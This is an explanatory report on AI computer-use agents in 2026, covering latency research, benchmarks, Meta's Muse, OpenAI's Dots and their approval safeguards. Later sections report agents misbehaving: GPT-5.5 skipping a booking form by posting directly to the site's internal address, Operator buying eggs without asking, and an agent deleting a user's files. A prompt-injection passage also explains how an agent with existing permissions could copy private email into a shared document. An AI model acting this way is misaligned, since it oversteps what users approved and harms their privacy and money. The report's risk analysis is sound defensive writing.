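For very short deadlines, even one ordinary model call takes too long. Dong and colleagues had the model do most of the work in the quiet period before the event. It prepares a short list of possible events and responses, for example "if the prompt asks for Enter, press Enter". When the screen changes, the same model only names the matching entry, and the harness carries out the prepared action.

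ChronotopeGym tested the use of a prepared list of actions with a prompt that asked for one of three keys and vanished after 650 milliseconds. Holo-3.1-35B-A3B, a model from H Company, pressed the right key in time in 21 of 42 trials (50%) when it generated an action in the ordinary way, and in 33 (79%) when it chose from a prepared list. Choosing an entry took about 273 milliseconds, compared with 411 for generating an action. Preparing a fixed series of key presses without checking the prompt never worked.

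The method needs about 2.4 seconds of quiet before the prompt. When the prompt came after one second or less, the list was not ready and the agent failed every time. The method also uses about three times as many tokens in total.

A badly sized list can cause wrong actions as well as missed ones. In a version with five possible keys, a list with room for seven entries led to a wrong key press in 15 of 42 trials. The model often filled the spare entries with a default action for unknown prompts, and the harness carried it out.

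On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, the agent completed six with prepared answers and seven without. Prepared answers helped on four dashboard tasks where the model could list the correct response in advance. The agent did better without them when the response depended on several steps, or on a position or value that appeared only later.

A prepared list could not solve Moving Balloon, because it would contain the decision to click but not the coordinates. Chronotope's updates supply the coordinates. The two methods could work together if the model prepared the type of action and separate software filled in the position at the last moment.

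### A small model that watches the screen

Su and colleagues tried a more general approach than task-specific updates. Their system, NightWatch, adds a small 0.8-billion-parameter model that monitors the screen while the main model works. The small model answers 16 fixed questions that apply to any application, such as whether a dialog has appeared, whether the target is still there and whether the page has finished loading.

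NightWatch uses fixed rules to choose an intervention based on the answers. It can interrupt the main model's reasoning, cancel an action whose target has disappeared, or end a wait as soon as the screen is ready.

On 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, this cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33%. The success rate was about the same, at 68.0% compared with 66.3%. On 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of about two tasks.

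After an interruption or a cancelled action, NightWatch restarts the step with a new screenshot. Chen and Wang's results suggest this should work well for a dialog that opens once and poorly for a target that keeps moving. NightWatch's main advantage over Chronotope is that it doesn't need new update rules for each task.

### Tests of the leading commercial models

Chen and Wang tested no commercial models on ChronotopeGym, and Dong and colleagues also used only models they could run themselves. Liu and colleagues included o3, which dates from 2025. Li and Shi tested several commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but the models' developers have since released much stronger ones.

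*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark has 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction without exceeding a price limit, and 20 games, such as steering a moving snake. The models receive one screenshot per second with the clickable elements marked, so most failures should not come from poor grounding.

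In real time, the best success rate was 44%. GPT-6 Astra at high effort was the most consistent, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 36% of the tasks.

Waiting had a large effect. The table shows success rates at high reasoning effort. In the last column, the clock advances one second for every 64 tokens the model generates, however fast the company's servers are.

| Model | Clock paused | Clock running | Clock tied to tokens |
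|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 24% | 34% |

Both models did better when the clock depended on tokens instead of real time, so slow servers or network delays probably explain part of the drop. But Opus 5 was still 40 points below its paused score, so faster servers would not close that gap if the model kept writing as much before each action.

Jev 1.13, a model that returns a decision directly instead of writing text, responded in under a second but completed only 8% of the tasks in all three attempts.

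On the games, people completed 72.0% and the best agent completed 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But on the web tasks, people completed only 7.3%, while Astra completed 52.2%. Tang and colleagues suggest that people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. The low human score also suggests that the web tasks allow much less time than most real websites do, so Astra could fail them and still be fast enough for ordinary browsing.

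Realtime-Bench has no equivalent of Replay and does not sort failures into missed, stale, invalidated and late. It shows that leading models lose much of their accuracy in real time, but it does not measure how many of those failures a last-moment update to the click would prevent.

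## Muse, Dots and other agents on sale in 2026

The agents that Meta and OpenAI launched in September 2026 mostly do household tasks that can wait, such as watching for a cheaper internet plan, so slow clicks matter less. By then, models were also far more accurate than Operator's had been in January 2025. If slowness and errors held back the early products, the new ones should attract many more users. Muse, Meta's agent, quickly gained millions of users. But the companies also lowered prices, added ways to log in and pay, and connected their agents directly to other services, so Muse's popularity does not show which change mattered.

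### Muse and its gatekeeper

Meta launched Muse in the US on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents it as an agent that helps people with their goals and also suggests ideas. Users write to it in a chat that resembles a text thread. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), each Muse works on its own virtual machine in Meta's cloud and uses a browser that the user can watch.

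Muse reaches some services without the browser. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, listed connecting Muse to email and calendars among the popular uses. For purchases, Muse can use a connection from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts.

A separate system called Sentinel controls everything that leaves the virtual machine. According to SiliconANGLE, it compares each action with the permissions the user has already given and prompts the user if none applies. A permission can cover reading but not writing, or apply to a single transaction. The agent never receives the user's real passwords and cannot override Sentinel.

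This is a stronger safeguard than Operator had. Operator relied on its model to decide when to ask for confirmation, and the model sometimes failed to ask when it should have. Sentinel does not rely on Muse's decisions in the same way, though an overly broad permission can still allow a mistake.

Muse can require the user's approval for actions such as purchases and emails, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*. It can pay with a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the user's own card details. Meta executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving without thinking. Muse therefore asks about sensitive actions and proceeds with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised.

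### Dots, with 4,000 apps and a browser

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) introduced Dots on 29 September as agents that keep working between conversations. They run on GPT-6 Astra, which was among the fastest of the accurate models in the cua-speedrun tests, and each has its own cloud computer. The user gives a Dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and sets what it may do alone. *OpenAI presenta Dots* (Luis A., 2026) reports that more than 4,000 apps are available.

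Some of the examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* probably require little screen use. A Dot with access to email could notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill without opening a browser. Looking for apartments across several websites is more likely to need a browser. To get a refund on a TV whose price has dropped by $300, a Dot might find the receipt through an email connection and then fill in a form on the shop's website. It is hard to judge from such examples how much of the work goes through the screen, but on 2 December OpenAI let Dots sign in to websites with saved logins, which would have been of little use if direct connections already covered most of what people wanted.

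Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes when a Dot needs the user's approval. The user approves the first login to a site, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires. A setting makes the Dot ask before opening each new site. OpenAI designed Dots to ask before a payment or a booking, and users must carry out the most sensitive actions themselves, such as transferring money or changing a password.

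Payments can also go through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI added in November for US subscribers. A Dot prepares the purchase, and the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI wants to eventually give agents more control.

A check of this kind would have stopped Operator from buying eggs for a reviewer without asking, but it may not cover every purchase. The reviewer's card was saved on the shop's website, and a Dot signed in to such a site might be able to pay without using Wallet. In that case, the main protection is again that the agent asks first.

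Developers can build similar products with OpenAI's Agents API, which gained computer use on the day OpenAI launched Dots (OpenAI, 2026). Their agents work in a browser that OpenAI hosts, while the developer's application handles approvals for logins and access to websites.

### Ten million accounts

The published figures for Muse measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
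| More than 10 million | People in the US and Canada who had set up an account by October | CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) |
| More than 4 million | People who use it in some way each week | The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* |
| More than 3 million | People who give it at least one prompt a week | The Information |
| About 25% | Share of people who created a Muse and now use it daily | Сизов |

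If the 25% applies to all 10 million accounts, about 2.5 million people use Muse every day. The weekly figures come from Meta's internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when there may have been fewer accounts, so dividing 3 million by 10 million would not reliably give the share of active users. The Fortune headline *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also equates opening an account with using the agent.

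None of these numbers measures completed tasks. The weekly total includes people who only chat with Muse, as well as people who ask it to book a table, watch it fail and then book by phone.

Purchases are better evidence, because a paid order means that the agent at least reached the checkout. Zuckerberg said that demand was high enough for Meta to ask Stripe, which provides Muse's payment cards, to raise credit limits. He also said that purchases averaged over $200 among at least some of the people who shop through Muse. These figures suggest that some users trust the agent with their money, but they don't measure how many attempts failed, how often the user had to help or how many orders were wrong.

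Even less is known about how many people use Dots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT as a whole in its announcement of Wallet, but most of them could not use Dots at the time because the agents were limited to the more expensive plans.

### Is computer use solved?

In September 2026, Furze concluded that computer use had "for the most part, been solved", citing the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Furze tried the agents on a few simple tasks, most of which came up while writing the article. Furze also regularly uses Anthropic's Chrome extension to manage parts of a website, update course materials and do administrative work.

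Regular use is better evidence than a demonstration, because someone who had to redo most of the work would probably stop delegating it. But this evidence comes from one experienced user, who chooses the tasks and sells courses on AI. The programmer Reece (2026) had a similar impression of Astra, which cropped complicated areas of a picture "very quickly" in the image editor Acorn. Such cropping is a harder test of clicking than filling in a web form, but Reece doesn't report how long it took.

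Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in July. It describes agents as unreliable, slow and expensive, and argues that doing the work oneself is still easier. The company develops a model for operating interfaces in real time, so it has a commercial interest in finding the existing approach inadequate. The article also predates both models that persuaded Furze.

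The article mainly argues that agents often avoid the interface. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to book a hotel suite. It read the website's code, found the internal address to which the booking form sends its data, and submitted the reservation there instead of using the form. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Opus model both bought a train ticket in a similar way. Steelman Labs considers this wasteful, because working out how a website functions internally is harder than clicking a button. It infers that the models do this because they cannot use interfaces as well as people do, and that larger models and more tokens will not solve the problem.

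Steelman Labs writes that agents bypassed most OSWorld 2.0 tasks instead of solving them as intended. But the benchmark developers counted this in most of GPT-5.5's runs and only a few of Opus 4.7's, so avoiding the interface was more a behavior of one leading model than a limit common to all of them. A model may also use code because it is faster.

The evidence on speed and accuracy is dated. Steelman Labs cites a completion rate of 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, the best at the time. Fable 5.1 later scored twice that on a modified version of the benchmark, and Astra spent far less time on such tasks than a skilled person would. Larger and better-trained models brought large gains, at least on screens that mostly stay still.

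The company's case is stronger on moving screens. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reactions and mouse control. People succeed at these tasks more than 95% of the time, and models do far worse. The October tests on Realtime-Bench support the same conclusion for newer models.

Much of the disagreement is about what "solved" should mean. Furze asks whether an agent can do useful jobs, such as website administration, where most pages don't change until the next click. Steelman Labs requires an agent to operate any interface that a person can. An agent could meet Furze's standard for years without meeting Steelman Labs' standard. Furze's standard also leaves out how often the agent gets long jobs completely right.

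### Instructions hidden in web pages

Prompt injection has been a known risk since Anthropic's 2024 beta. In tests before Muse's launch, such attacks occasionally got past its safeguards, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). That could mean one attempt in ten or one in a thousand, but even a low rate is a risk because an attacker can place the same malicious text on many pages and needs it to work only once per victim.

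OpenAI says in its help pages, quoted by Xcelcor, that the defences in Dots reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". When ChatGPT agent launched in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar warning and, according to PC Gamer, advised users to give the agent only the access it needed. The risk remained even though the best OSWorld scores rose a long way between the two warnings.

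Higher scores on the same benchmarks would not remove the risk of an agent following malicious instructions, because OSWorld tests whether an agent carries out its user's instructions, not whether it resists malicious ones from others. A more capable agent that accepts a malicious instruction will be better at carrying it out. Sentinel or a payment check can stop some attacks, but not one that uses an action the user has already allowed. For example, an agent with permission to read a user's email and post to a shared document could copy private messages into that document without triggering a new permission request.

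### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Agents can also cause harm without being attacked. According to Axios, Summer Yue of Meta wrote on X that an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from Yue's Mac after Yue gave it access to email. When Muse launched, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in a statement carried by Fast Company Middle East that agents acting with little input could "leak sensitive medical information, or even deplete bank accounts".

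Better accuracy should make such mistakes less common, but people who trust an agent more will also give it more to do. OpenAI found that Operator without safeguards made about five potentially serious errors per 100 requests. At that rate, someone who delegated ten requests a day would have one such error every two days on average. At a tenth of that rate, they would still have one about every 20 days.

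A rising benchmark score would not even guarantee that fall, because the score can leave out side effects. Backups, restricted access and approvals would help with any model, but approvals take up the user's time. In the earlier example of a two-minute task, spending 30 seconds approving a login and a payment would raise the success rate the agent needs to save time from 47% to 67%. Even an agent that never fails would then take 70 seconds of the user's attention instead of 40.

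This is less of a problem for standing jobs. A person who asks a Dot to watch an internet bill writes the instruction once and might need to approve something only when the price changes. Many people would never check the bill without an agent, so the agent saves them money rather than time.

### Websites that refuse agents

Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. It is one of several services preparing for many agents persistently trying to get scarce tickets and reservations.

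Some websites block agents by accident. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) tells businesses that they need to avoid this and that their fraud checks must recognise legitimate purchases by agents. OpenAI is offering them tools and guidance, and shops that want the sales have a reason to cooperate.

Resy's objection is different, and a better agent would probably strengthen it, because an agent that reacts faster and checks constantly for a free table has an advantage over people who book by hand. A higher-scoring agent might get past automated defences more easily, but it still wouldn't have permission to use the site. Only the sites' operators can grant that, perhaps by agreement with the companies that sell agents.

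### Price

Operator cost $200 a month at launch. Muse has a free tier, with larger allowances for $20 and $100 a month. Dots required a Pro plan from $100 until 2 December, when OpenAI included them in the $20 Plus plan (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026) asked Altman why Dots had started with Pro subscribers only. Altman answered that Dots use a lot of computing power, and that a limited release would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI says efficiency improvements made the wider release possible.

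At the prices Aggarwal and colleagues paid for Astra, $20 would cover about 38 short OSWorld tasks at low reasoning effort, or fewer than three OSWorld 2.0 tasks at high effort. OpenAI's own costs may be well below those prices, and many subscribers will use less than they pay for. Even so, a flat monthly fee of $20 cannot cover many hours of such work unless the cost per task falls.

Better models can lower that cost by taking fewer steps, but a higher score doesn't guarantee a lower cost. Opus 4.8 had the best completion rate in the first OSWorld 2.0 results and also the highest cost per task. Faster models can also cost extra. On the day it launched Dots, OpenAI introduced a $500 plan that includes a faster version of Astra for its work and programming tools.

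Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and recover its costs by charging businesses a fee on sales that the agent helps to complete. Zuckerberg expects to make the service more than ten times as cost-efficient. The fee may give some businesses another reason to refuse agents.

### When the screen is unnecessary

Furze's own set-up shows how much an agent can do without using a screen. Furze's main AI is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a small Mac with no display attached. It can access all of Furze's files and takes typed commands from a phone.

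An agent that connects directly to a calendar through a programming interface receives the exact dates as text, and it does not have to find a button or wait for a page to load. Once a service has such a connection, fewer people need computer use for it. In October, OpenAI added one for Apple's iCloud mail and calendars.

Higher scores would make using the screen a better fallback, but direct connections would keep this advantage. Agents still need the fallback because many shops, government offices and older office programs offer no suitable connection, and some features exist only in the visible interface. If connections spread, computer use could account for a shrinking share of what agents do even as it becomes more accurate.

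### What the usage figures leave open

On 2 December, Dots became available for a fifth of the previous minimum price. OpenAI also added website logins that day and extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the US. A sudden rise in use with the same model could have come from any of the three changes, so it would not have shown that price had been the obstacle.

Muse has the same problem on a larger scale, because its success where other agents struggled could have many causes. Compared with Operator, it has newer models, a free tier, stricter controls, direct connections and promotion by a company with billions of users. Availability alone is not enough for an agent to succeed. Furze has yet to meet anyone who knows that Microsoft's Edge browser includes an agent, and OpenAI retired Atlas, the browser it built around its own agent.

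The usage figures above are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and neither are Furze's and Reece's reports, which describe successful use without measuring it. Companies could distinguish between them by recording how each attempted task ended, for example with a wrong result, a blocked website, a refused approval, an exhausted allowance or a user who got tired of waiting. They would also need to record whether the agent used the screen or a direct connection, because a purchase through Muse is weak evidence about computer use if the agent made it through a direct connection.
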